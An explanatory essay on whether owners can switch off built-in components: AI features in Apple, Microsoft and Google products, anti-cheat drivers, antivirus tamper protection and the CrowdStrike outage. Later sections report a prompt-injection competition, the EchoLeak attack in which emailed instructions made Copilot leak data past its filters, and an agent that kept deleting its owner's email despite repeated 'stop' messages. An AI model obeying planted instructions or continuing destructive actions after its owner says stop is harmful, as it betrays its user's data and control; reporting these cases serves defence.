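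Gruber's second point, from October, favours a switch. He wrote that some institutions have rules against AI and won't allow macOS 27 until they can remove Apple Intelligence, so they also can't buy new Macs that run only macOS 27. Simply not using the features doesn't help them. Lovejoy thought Apple might have to support removal officially to protect its sales, although he called the people who reject all AI tools a "vocal minority".

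Whether an institution can use macOS 27 depends on what its rules forbid. A US defence security rule for the previous version, macOS 26, says that Apple Intelligence features using AI outside the device "must be disabled" because they could leak data. Tenable's *The macOS system must disable Apple Intelligence Writing Tools* gives the prescribed remedy, a configuration profile that turns off Writing Tools. An organisation with a rule like that can probably use macOS 27, provided Apple's restrictions cover every feature that contacts a server. An organisation that forbids AI models on its machines can't, because even a fully restricted Mac still stores them.

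Most complaints now concern storage, clutter and principle. But MacRumors cites a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Siri may become "more like an agent" as early as 2027, and test versions of iOS 27.3 contain code for remembering the user's relationships, routines and health. If Apple ships both, owners will have much more reason to want a complete off switch than they had when the main drawback was 14 GB of lost storage.

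### Copilot and agents on Windows

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for its AI assistant and for many AI features in its other products, so "removing Copilot" is ambiguous. In 2025 Microsoft offered no supported way to remove Copilot completely from Windows. People could uninstall the Copilot app like any other, but the AI features in programs such as the Edge browser, Notepad and Paint remained.

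In January 2026 Microsoft began testing a policy that let administrators of managed PCs uninstall the ordinary Copilot app for their users. It applied only if the PC also had Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version; the user had not installed the ordinary app personally; and nobody had opened that app in the previous 28 days. Every PC that qualified therefore still had Microsoft 365 Copilot after the removal, so the policy was better suited to removing a duplicate than to keeping AI off a machine.

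In April 2026, Microsoft extended the option to remove the Copilot app beyond test versions of Windows. Administrators can remove it by policy on the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, and the owner of a home PC can uninstall it from the list of installed apps. The policy uninstalls the app only once, and users can reinstall it after either method. Both methods leave in place Phi Silica and the other models that Windows stores separately, so Windows can still run AI without Copilot.

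Microsoft was more cautious with agents. The "experimental agentic features" setting, which turns on the agents in its preview, is off by default. This is a much better default than Apple's, since a household that does nothing gets no agents. But on a shared PC, the administrator decides for everyone. Other users can avoid using the agents, but they can't keep the feature off themselves.

### Chrome, Android and Edge

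Chrome users can switch off the browser's built-in AI model, but deleting its files alone may not remove it for good. The browser stores a small version of Google's Gemini model on the computer, in a folder named "OptGuideOnDeviceModel". *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (Cuevas, 2026) explains how to stop the download. Nektony (2026), which sells software for uninstalling apps, warns that Chrome can download the files again if the owner deletes the folder but leaves certain settings on. To prevent this, the owner can turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's system settings, along with any related experimental options, before deleting the folder.

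Users can avoid a browser's AI more easily than an operating system's. A reader commenting on the guide by Cuevas suggested the simpler method of not installing Chrome, and someone who dislikes Chrome's AI can switch to another browser in a few minutes. One option is Firefox, which has a single panel for blocking its AI features. A Mac owner who objects to Apple Intelligence has to stay on an old version of macOS or replace the operating system.

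On Android phones, Gemini is both an app and a set of services. The owner can usually disable the app in settings, and on some phones can uninstall it. The small model that other apps use runs through a separate system service, so disabling the app doesn't necessarily stop the model. Another setting controls whether Google keeps a history of conversations, but even with the history off, Google stores conversations for up to 72 hours.

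Microsoft has tested a switch for the AI features in Edge, but most people can't rely on it until it reaches the regular version of the browser. Companies often change or drop features during testing.

A general switch can also be so broad that few people will use it. Consumer Reports describes a "Smart Features" setting in Gmail that turns off almost everything related to AI, but also the spelling and grammar checks. People who want to keep the spelling checker have to find and turn off the newer AI features one by one. The vendor chooses which features to bundle together, which determines how much people lose by switching them off.

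### The controls compared

None of the official controls lets the owner independently verify that the component has stopped. In the table, "disable" and "remove" refer only to the part named in the first column.

| Product | Degree of "off" available | Who holds the switch | Does it survive updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence in macOS 27 and iOS 27 | Hide or disable individual features; no official removal of the models | User; parent through Screen Time; administrator on managed devices | Uncertain; earlier opt-outs did not survive the upgrade to version 27 |
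| Apple Intelligence with RemoveMacAI (Mac only) | Disable the features and remove the models, unofficially | Administrator of the Mac | Blocks known downloads, but Apple could change them |
| Copilot app on Windows 11 | Remove the app; AI features in other programs stay | User; administrator through a policy on Pro, Enterprise and Education | Not guaranteed; the policy removes the app once |
| Agentic features on Windows 11 | Disable; off by default | Administrator, for everyone on the PC | Unknown |
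| Chrome's on-device model | Disable in settings, then remove the files | User | Deleted files can return if the setting stays on |
| Gemini on Android | Disable the app, or remove it on some phones; the shared model may stay | User | Unknown; varies by phone |
| AI features in Edge | Disable, in test versions | User | Unknown |

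## Does system integrity require that a component stay on?

One of the vendors' reasons for withholding an off switch is to protect the computer from attackers. Malware often starts by disabling a computer's defences. If the owner can stop the antivirus program with a click, malware running with the owner's rights may be able to stop it too, and then nothing on the machine will alert the owner. This is the integrity argument, and some laws that give people control over their devices make exceptions for it.

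The argument also applies when the adversary is the user. Someone who cheats in an online game wants to disable the software that would catch him, and his cheating harms the other players. Confirming that a real person pressed the button doesn't stop him, because he is the one pressing it. Intruders and cheating owners require different defences, and vendors have tried to build both.

### Tamper protection in antivirus software

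Microsoft's Defender antivirus has a feature called tamper protection, which is meant to stop intruders from turning off its defences. According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, attackers disable security features to reach data and install malware more easily, and an attempt to do so typically means that a larger attack has taken place. Tamper protection keeps real-time scanning, behaviour monitoring, cloud checks and updates on. Windows blocks attempts to tamper with these settings, though a blocked change sometimes appears to succeed.

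The owner of a home PC can still turn all of this off. According to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, administrators can use the Windows Security app to switch off tamper protection or change the settings it guards, but other apps can't do either. Tamper protection is on by default, and Windows Security shows a yellow warning if someone turns it off.

On a company's machines, the security team controls the setting, and individual employees can't change it. The team can exempt particular devices, or put one into a "troubleshooting mode" that temporarily suspends the protection and then restores the locked settings. A company can also use a different antivirus product. Microsoft makes Defender passive by default when another product is installed on a PC enrolled in its business security service, and active again when that product is removed.

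Microsoft still lets users turn off its antivirus software, but it has blocked most of the ways to do so. This is a problem for any vendor who argues that system integrity rules out an off switch, since antivirus software is one of the clearest examples of a necessary defence on a PC.

The design can't stop a phone scammer from talking the owner through the menus. It also depends on Windows distinguishing a person's clicks from a program's, which would be harder with an AI agent that clicks and types as a person would. A vendor that ships such an agent would have to keep it out of the security settings.

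### Why Vanguard loaded at every start

Owners who cheat at online games are a harder problem, and Vanguard is the best test of how much privilege is justified to stop them. Vanguard is the anti-cheat software of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and VALORANT. From 2020, Vanguard's kernel driver loaded every time the PC started, whether or not anyone meant to play.

Riot can prevent some cheating without anti-cheat software on the player's PC. Its servers can reject impossible claims, such as unlimited ammunition. But a fast shooting game has to send the PC some information about opponents the player can't yet see. A cheat that reads this information lets the player see through walls, and the server can't detect it directly.

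Anti-cheat software on the PC can look for such a cheat, but it needs accurate information from the operating system. Riot Games' */dev/null*, a post published before Vanguard's release, explained that user-mode software has to rely on the kernel to report what is in memory, and that cheats had begun running in the kernel and falsifying those reports. Riot therefore wanted its own kernel driver.

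Riot's anti-cheat driver starts with the machine, whereas other companies had drivers that started with the game. Koskinas, Riot's anti-cheat lead, explains why in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, calling it the "Who Loads First?" problem. Windows normally refuses drivers that lack a valid signature, but some correctly signed drivers have security flaws. A cheat can use one of these to get into the kernel, then unload the flawed driver. An anti-cheat driver that starts later finds nothing suspicious, because the flawed driver is gone and information from the kernel is no longer reliable. Hundreds of these flawed drivers exist, and Microsoft can't block them all without disabling hardware that people still use. Some of that hardware can't get a corrected driver because its manufacturer no longer exists.

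Vanguard dealt with this by loading first, at startup. It kept a list of the vulnerable drivers that cheaters favoured and unloaded itself if one of them loaded. The game would not start if it couldn't find Vanguard's driver. So if Vanguard was still running when the player launched the game, no driver on the list had loaded since startup.

Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020), who worked on security, privacy and anti-cheat at Riot, told players that they could still uninstall VALORANT's anti-cheat driver at any time, although the game would not run without it.

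It is hard to say how much the early start achieved. Koskinas reports that cheaters appear in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across the two games, but that counts only the cheaters Riot caught, and he gives no comparable figure for a driver that starts with the game. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, protects its Windows games with a kernel driver that now runs only during play and may always have done so. Riot's reasoning about the flawed drivers is sound, but Epic, a large competitor, evidently decided to accept the gap.

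### A record in place of a watchman

On 24 June 2026, Riot announced a mode in which Vanguard loads when a Riot game starts and unloads when the player exits. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) credits the Runtime Driver Attestation Report, a feature of Windows 11 version 25H2 that records drivers while Vanguard is not running.

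The feature extends the fingerprinting that Windows already did at startup. The TPM security chip holds a value that software can extend but can't set to a number of its choosing. When a driver loads, Windows computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the driver's code changes. The chip then combines that fingerprint with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ driver's fingerprint)

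H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two numbers end to end. Each value depends on all the drivers before it and on their order.

Suppose a PC loads a mouse driver, then a flawed driver that a cheat exploits, then an audio driver. The cheat unloads the flawed driver and removes it from the list that Windows will provide. Anyone checking the list repeats the calculation with the two remaining drivers and gets a different value from the one in the chip. To avoid this mismatch, the cheat would have to find another sequence of fingerprints that produces the chip's value, which a good hash function makes practically impossible.

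A program gets the driver list by calling Microsoft's *GetRuntimeAttestationReport* function. It supplies a 32-byte number so that a cheat can't replay an old, clean report. The signed report comes from the Secure Kernel, a small part of Windows that runs in memory the ordinary kernel can't alter. Koskinas says the report contains only each driver's name and hash. Riot checks it for vulnerable drivers when the game launches, so Vanguard no longer has to be running when drivers load.

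Microsoft had been working towards something like this for years. In *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018), the company described a future in which broken security promises would be observable even after an attacker had compromised the kernel.

The new record shows that a driver loaded, but not what the driver did. A flawed driver passes the check if nobody has identified it as flawed, though it would have passed Vanguard's own list as well. The record covers only drivers, so it would not show an AI assistant that runs as a service.

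Riot offers on-demand loading only on PCs that meet six requirements:

| Requirement | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Windows 11 version 25H2 or later | Records drivers that load after startup |
| TPM 2.0 | Keeps the running hash outside the reach of ordinary software |
| Secure Boot | Stops altered startup code from changing Windows as it loads |
| Virtualization-Based Security (VBS) | Creates the isolated memory; also turns on Microsoft's blocklist of vulnerable drivers |
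| Hypervisor-Protected Code Integrity (HVCI) | Checks kernel code before it can run |
| Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU) | Restricts the memory that plug-in hardware can read |

Riot sets these conditions because Microsoft treats the driver report as valid only when the five security features in the table are active.

About 34% of Riot's players had PCs that already qualified for the new mode, and Koskinas put the growth at one to two percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would reach roughly 40% to 45% by December 2026. Only about 3% had hardware that could not qualify. The remaining 63% or so could use the new mode if they changed their settings, mostly in the PC's firmware menus, where Koskinas warns that mistakes are easy to make.

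They might also lose some performance. Tom's Hardware notes that many players leave VBS and HVCI off because they slightly but noticeably reduce the frame rate. It also notes that Microsoft's blocklist can disable older accessories. Players who do nothing keep the driver that loads at startup.

For six years, Riot had a respectable technical justification for its always-on driver, because it needed trustworthy information about what had happened before the game started. Keeping its own driver running was one way to get that information, and in 2020 perhaps the only good one. An operating system update then removed most of that justification. A vendor who says that a component must never stop should be able to explain what the component detects or prevents when nobody is using it, and why the operating system can't do that instead.

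### Easy Anti-Cheat on Linux

Epic Games has gone further on Linux, whose users can change and rebuild the kernel themselves. Its *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (14 October 2026) introduced a second version of Easy Anti-Cheat for Linux that installs no kernel driver. A system service runs only while someone is playing a protected game. It works with eBPF programs, small pieces of code that the kernel checks for safety and then runs. Epic's code therefore still runs inside the kernel, but it is much more confined than a driver.

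Fortnite became the first game to use it, in a test version that Epic Games' *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026) announced on 2 December. Linuxiac's *Fortnite Is Finally Playable on Linux Thanks to Easy Anti-Cheat v2* (2026) lists the requirements, which resemble Riot's. The PC needs TPM 2.0, Secure Boot, a record of startup stored in the TPM and, unless it is a handheld, an active IOMMU. The kernel and its add-ons must be signed with recognised keys. The owner must disable kexec, which starts a new kernel from the running one, and turn on a security module for eBPF.

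The last requirement, kernel lockdown, limits the owner's control most directly. Linux has an administrator account, root, that can normally do anything. Lockdown stops even root from loading unsigned kernel add-ons or writing directly to the machine's memory. The anti-cheat service can rely on the kernel because the owner has less power over the computer while lockdown is on.

Epic also decides whose signatures count by maintaining the list of accepted keys, though it hopes to make the list open source and has invited contributions. Someone who builds a personal kernel can't play Fortnite on it. Linux distributions, the packaged versions that most people install, have begun to adapt. Goodtech's *Double avancée pour le jeu sous Linux* (2026) reports that CachyOS added a separate signed kernel for Easy Anti-Cheat in November.

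Epic also limited the burden by running the check only when a protected game launches and by showing an error message, rather than banning the player, when the check fails (Rudra, 2026, *Epic Games Wants Linux Gamers. It's Rebuilding EAC For Fortnite*). Players can keep one startup option for protected games and another, with their own kernel and keys, for everything else.

Matthew Garrett, a security developer who works on Linux and firmware, doubted that the checks would hold. In *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, published the day after Epic's announcement, Garrett (2026) argues that a server can confirm that a report comes from a genuine security chip, but on most PCs it can't confirm that the report describes the machine running the game. A company can confirm this for its own computers because it knows which chip is in each one, but a game company has no such record of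 its players' PCs. Garrett allows that the cost and the risk of losing a banned chip may deter enough cheaters for practical purposes. He wrote before anyone could play Fortnite this way, so he is criticizing the design rather than reporting cheating in the game.

His criticism matters less for intruders than for cheating owners, because it assumes that someone with physical access to the hardware wants the report to be false. Malware that arrives by email has no physical access, and the owner wants an accurate report. Remote attestation is therefore more dependable when the owner wants it to work, as most people do if they are worried about an attacker switching off their antivirus program.

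The criticism also does little to support always-on drivers. If a cheater can make a PC misreport how it started, a driver that loads during startup can't reliably verify the system around it either. Epic considers all of this a stopgap. In the long term, it hopes for an operating system that isolates the game from tampering and keeps the player's data away from both the game company and the anti-cheat software. Epic says several attempts at this have failed to catch on.

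### Refusing the service instead

On-demand loading lets the owner decide when an anti-cheat component runs, but the game company can still refuse access to anyone who turns it off. Critics can fairly say that attestation moves the compulsion from the device to the service.

Game companies already exclude players on these grounds. Epic Games required Secure Boot, a TPM and an IOMMU for every Fortnite tournament on PC from 19 February 2026, as announced in *New Fortnite Anti-Cheat PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action*. Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for Battlefield 6, which shut out Linux users and older PCs, according to Maruccia's *Battlefield 6 anti-cheat system requires Secure Boot*. Fortnite does not yet run under Linux on Valve's Steam Deck and Steam Machine because they lack the Secure Boot features Epic relies on, and Epic says "the ball is in Valve's court".

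When a game requires a component to stay on during a match, people who refuse can accept not playing, and the other players have a real interest in the requirement. The requirement also ends when the match does. Sony BMG's 2007 settlement let the company attach a similar condition to its discs.

This trade-off becomes worse for the owner as the service becomes harder to do without. A bank or an employer can demand the same kind of signed report as a game company, and few people can manage without access to their wages. If such a service required a component that had nothing to do with its own security, the owner could still turn the component off, but only by losing access to a service they need.

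The conditions for playing can also become stricter. Koskinas writes that Riot prefers incentives to requirements, but he expects to keep the checks optional only until players reach the most competitive levels or use the strangest devices. Riot already requires some suspicious accounts to use a TPM built into the processor before they can continue in competitive play. It can also ban the chip's permanent key, so a banned cheater may have to replace the processor. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reported a player's claim that a used processor had arrived with somebody else's ban. Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story. If a ban did carry over this way, uninstalling Vanguard would not lift it, because the ban is on Riot's side.

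### Guards and components that act for the user

Antivirus and anti-cheat programs are guard components, which exist to stop attackers or cheats from doing harm. Most of the AI that vendors now build into devices instead summarises messages, rewrites text, or acts for the user by opening files and sending mail. The integrity argument applies poorly to this kind of AI because an attacker would gain less by switching it off than by switching off a guard component.

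An attacker can work undisturbed after disabling an antivirus program, but disabling an AI agent ends the attacker's ability to exploit it through prompt injection, which works only while the agent is running. Concern about integrity is therefore a reason to give the owner a dependable off switch for the agent.

The argument does apply to some AI components. A model that looks for malware or warns of a fraudulent phone call is a guard, and so are the safeguards built into an agent, such as a filter that tries to catch planted instructions. A vendor has good reason to stop people from switching off such a filter while the agent can still access their mail, particularly if the agent could then be used to send fraudulent messages to others. But the filter is not needed once the agent stops. It can run whenever the agent runs, just as Vanguard now runs with the game, so nobody needs to keep the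 agent on for the sake of its safeguards.

Attackers might also disable an agent to hurt its user. For example, a malicious program or a hostile relative could turn off an assistant that a blind person relies on to describe the screen. Microsoft's tamper protection suggests letting only an authorised person change the setting. The same restriction could keep a disabled agent from turning back on without its owner's consent.

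The difficult cases are components that combine security with other features. A vendor might use one background service to warn about scams and to summarise email. An owner who wanted only the warnings would have to accept the summaries too. The vendor could truthfully say that switching off the service would make the device less safe, but only because the vendor had bundled the features. Two services, or one service with separate permissions, would let the owner keep the warnings and turn off the summaries.

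Microsoft's 2026 plans for Windows treated security software and its AI assistant differently. After studying billions of driver loads, Microsoft scheduled a stricter policy on which older drivers the kernel trusts, starting in trial mode with the April update. Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks Legacy Drivers in Windows 11 With New Kernel Security Policy* adds that the company was exploring ways to cut unnecessary Copilot features.

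A component that guards a system's integrity can fail like any other software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows PCs. Protecting integrity is a reason to secure the component's off switch, and sometimes to let a service require that the component be running, but it doesn't show that the owner should have no way to turn it off.

### Dependencies, support costs and a uniform platform

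Vendors have other reasons for keeping a component on, and these apply to AI assistants as much as to security components. One is that other software depends on the component. Intel's Management Engine is an example, though its hidden off switch suggests that a PC needs only a few of the engine's modules, and only at startup.

Dependence on a language model is usually weaker than that. A mail program that can't summarise a message can still display it. Disabling a model that several programs share will remove a feature from each, and the owner should know which features before deciding. A vendor could fairly refuse to delete a shared file that the system needs to start, but it would have to show that the system needs it. Apple's models don't seem to be such files, since AppleInsider's Mac started normally without them.

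Support costs are a more substantial objection. Every independent switch doubles the number of configurations in which something can go wrong, so ten switches create 1,024 combinations, and no company tests them all. Companies also pay staff to answer calls from customers who report a missing feature that they turned off themselves.

This is a much stronger argument against many small switches than against one general switch. When a general switch is off, the settings under it have no effect, so it adds only one configuration to test. Apple removed its general switch but kept many individual ones, which account for most of the combinations. The extra configuration would still need testing on every supported device and in every program that uses the models. A vendor may reasonably say that this costs money, but that is a different claim from saying that the device would be unsafe.

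The remaining reason is that developers find it easier to build on a feature if every customer has it. Microsoft applied this to security in *Help game developers build trusted communities* (2025), saying that developers can more easily distinguish genuine play from cheating when security features "stay on". An app developer could say much the same about a language model built into the system, because if some owners have disabled it, the app needs another way to do the model's job or must do without it.

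Riot's experience suggests that developers can cope with differences in the security of users' PCs. Its anti-cheat, Vanguard, runs on demand on fully secured machines and from startup on the rest, including those that can't meet the requirements at all. "We are happy to adapt our anti-cheat's strategy to the baseline security," Koskinas writes of the systems it protects. Riot does this while facing cheaters who pay for ways to defeat Vanguard. The developer of a writing tool only has to check whether the model is available and, if it isn't, grey out a button or ask the user to turn it on.

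## How far does the damage spread when a component fails and cannot be stopped?

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some machines stayed down for days. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number of devices, accounts and people that one failure can reach. The damage also depends on how long the failure lasts, and therefore on who can stop it.

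### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on company computers, partly through a kernel driver. Between software releases, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules. The rules are data rather than code, but the driver reads them inside the kernel.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the driver supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The error did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the driver never tried to read a 21st value. The automated tests missed the error because all 12 test cases also had a wildcard there.

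On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a real criterion in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release was written on the assumption that the driver would supply 21 values, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines the driver tried to read the missing 21st value, went past the end of its list and caused a memory fault. Because the driver runs in the kernel, the fault crashed Windows.

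CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows machines that were online during that time and had a recent version of Falcon could receive it. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, and CIO Dive reports that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

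Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon software, but they could not delay new rules. A two-hour delay would have kept the faulty file off a company's machines. CrowdStrike has since let customers delay new rules, and it now sends them to a small group of machines first. However, the rules are meant to catch new kinds of attack quickly, and delaying them slows that protection.

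### Why crashed machines needed hands-on repair

The corrected file could reach only a machine that stayed on long enough to download it. Falcon's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts early too, and many machines with the faulty file crashed every time they restarted. Some recovered after several restarts. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended plugging the machine into a wired network first, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi and gave the download a better chance of finishing before the crash.

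For the remaining machines, Microsoft's *KB5042421* describes a manual repair. Someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads Windows with only basic drivers, delete the faulty file from CrowdStrike's folder and restart. If the disk was encrypted, Windows might first ask for a recovery key, which slowed the repair. An employee could look up the key on a phone by signing in to a work account.

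Microsoft released a USB tool that automated part of the repair, and CrowdStrike introduced its own automated methods on 22 July. CrowdStrike says that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. Those percentages appear to cover every Windows machine with Falcon, including those that never crashed, so we can't infer from them how long a typical repair took.

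Safe mode worked as the off switch in this case because it depended on neither the failed driver nor the network. A button in Falcon or the Windows settings would have been useless on a machine that crashed before the user could reach it.

### Microsoft's changes since the outage

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 and later that year started a programme to make Windows more resilient. SecurityWeek reports that security vendors in Microsoft's partner scheme now have to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Microsoft also set out to let security products work outside the kernel, through the Windows endpoint security platform. Selected partners were due to receive a private preview in July 2025, and the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

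Microsoft's *What's next* describes a design in which security products run in user mode. Windows notifies the product of activity involving files, programs and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, and the product can have Windows block an action. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system, which people had to do by hand in 2024.

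Before the platform came out, experts told CIO Dive that moving security products out of the kernel would weaken them. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches developers how Windows works, said that software in user mode learns of a new program only after it has started, which may be too late if the program is quick. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, said that malware running at the same level as a security product has an equal chance of stopping that product.

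Microsoft met at least the first objection by keeping part of the work in the kernel. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered the platform and found a Microsoft kernel driver that collects events and applies rules supplied by the security products, including rules that can stop a program from starting. The driver accepts rules only from software with a particular credential and a protected status, so it should be hard for ordinary malware to supply its own.

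Security companies can therefore share one Microsoft driver instead of each needing its own. Microsoft wrote it in Rust, a programming language that guards against reading past the end of a list, whereas the Falcon code that failed was written in C++. A mistake by one security company should now be less likely to crash its customers' machines, but a mistake in Microsoft's driver could affect PCs with any of the products that use it. The shared driver is probably an improvement if Microsoft changes it rarely and tests it well.

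Most customers don't have the benefit yet. Sophos and Bitdefender plan their first products on the platform for the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to adopt it for Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender will still be in preview, and other vendors have given dates in the first half of that year. Some drivers will also remain. Alex Ionescu, a technology executive at CrowdStrike, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET had told CIO Dive to expect such a mixture.

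### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent typically runs in user mode, so a crash does little harm. An agent that malfunctions without crashing is more dangerous because it can keep opening files and sending messages with its user's authority.

Prompt injection is one cause of failure. Microsoft warned about it on 16 October 2025, when it described its experimental Windows agent, and on its support page it advises people to understand the security implications before they turn the feature on. One of the principles for Windows agents on that page is that agents are as open to attack as any other user or software, and that "their actions must be able to be contained".

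A year later, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a company post about confining agents on Windows 11, still said that agents' ability to work across files, networks and applications can introduce new security risks. Administrators also need to know an agent is there before they can stop it. In November 2026 Microsoft added controls that let a company's administrators find about 60 kinds of AI agent on employees' PCs and restrict the ones they haven't approved, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026).

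*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and conceal it. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so real attacks may succeed less often.

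In another respect, the rates understate the danger, because they count every attempt, including those of people still looking for something that worked. An attacker who finds one working text can send it to everyone who uses the same agent. Some of the attacks also worked on other companies' models. Those that had succeeded against the most resistant models worked on others between 44% and 81% of the time.

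### EchoLeak, a leak nobody could see

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found a serious injection flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve that email along with other material and follow the instructions. Copilot then puts confidential information in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's mail or chat program fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

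The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Copilot had protections against this sort of attack, including a filter for planted instructions and another that removed outside links, but the researchers got around each of them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. When a component runs in the vendor's data centre, a fix there can reach every user at once, which CrowdStrike's corrected file could not do.

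A user off switch would have helped very little during the roughly four months before the fix. Users had no reason to press it, because they saw nothing wrong and Microsoft hadn't announced the flaw. Microsoft had good reason to stay quiet, since an announcement would also have alerted attackers. A switch could have protected only people who had already turned Copilot off for some other reason. Being able to disable an unused component has a real benefit, but it comes from exposing less software to attack rather than from reacting quickly.

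### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue noticed almost at once that her AI agent was failing, but she couldn't stop it from where she was. Yue was director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini in her home and took orders by chat message. Willison (2026) quotes her posts describing what happened.

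Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to make room for more. By her account, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages in bulk, including everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep.

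Her screenshot shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The delete commands continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer, according to a later message to it reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

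Yue owned the machine and had every right to stop the program, but she had no way to do so remotely without going through the agent. A chat message saying "stop" is just more text for the model to process. The agent may not get to it until it has finished its current run of commands, and the model then has to interpret it correctly. Killing a process works through the operating system, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds.

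The agent later wrote an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again. The promise offers little protection if it exists only in the conversation, because another compaction could drop it as the first dropped her instruction.

The failure damaged only one inbox, so it spread far less than CrowdStrike's. But the weakness was probably not specific to Yue's copy, so anyone who gave the same version of the agent a similar instruction and a large enough inbox could have had the same problem, though at a different time.

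### When every copy fails alike

Copies of an AI model share its blind spots, just as copies of any program share its bugs, so an input that misleads one will tend to mislead the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that this defeats the common safety measure of having several agents check one another. If the agents all use the same underlying model, they can all fail on the same input.

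Using different models offers only limited protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five of them achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. Someone who switches to a rival assistant during an incident may therefore meet the same problem, whereas disabling both would end the exposure.

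Statistics shows why large numbers offer no protection against shared errors. Suppose that the size of each agent's error has variance σ², and that the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The average error of N agents then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the average error shrinks towards zero as N grows. With 10,000 agents, the typical size of the average error is 1% of a single agent's. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is about 45%, and adding another million agents would barely reduce it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents that trade in financial markets, where each agent's mistakes also move the prices the others react to.

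Simultaneous failures also take longer to repair. A company's IT staff can fix one crashed laptop in an afternoon, but on 19 July 2024 some teams had thousands to fix. A switch that each user can operate avoids this bottleneck because all the users can act at the same time.

### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula shows how much the ability to stop a component could be worth:

loss = devices × share affected × hours until stopped × cost per hour

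Suppose an AI assistant runs on 10 million devices, and a bad update makes it misbehave on 1% of them, or 100,000. Each hour of misbehaviour costs each affected user $20 in lost work. If users cannot turn the assistant off and the vendor's fix takes effect after 8 hours, the total loss is 100,000 × 8 × $20, or $16 million.

Now suppose users have a switch, and 60% of those affected use it after one hour. Those 60,000 people lose $20 each, or $1.2 million together. The other 40,000 wait the full 8 hours and lose $6.4 million. The total loss is $7.6 million, which is $8.4 million less than without the switch.

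Spread over all 10 million devices, the saving is $0.84 per device, so the switch pays for itself only if misuse costs less than that per device. Misuse here includes accidental shutoffs, support calls, and attackers or relatives turning the assistant off against the user's wishes. If the average case costs $200, the switch is worth having as long as fewer than 42,000 devices suffer one.

The $0.84 covers one incident. If such an incident happens every two years, misuse may cost only $0.42 per device per year. The result also changes a great deal with the assumptions:

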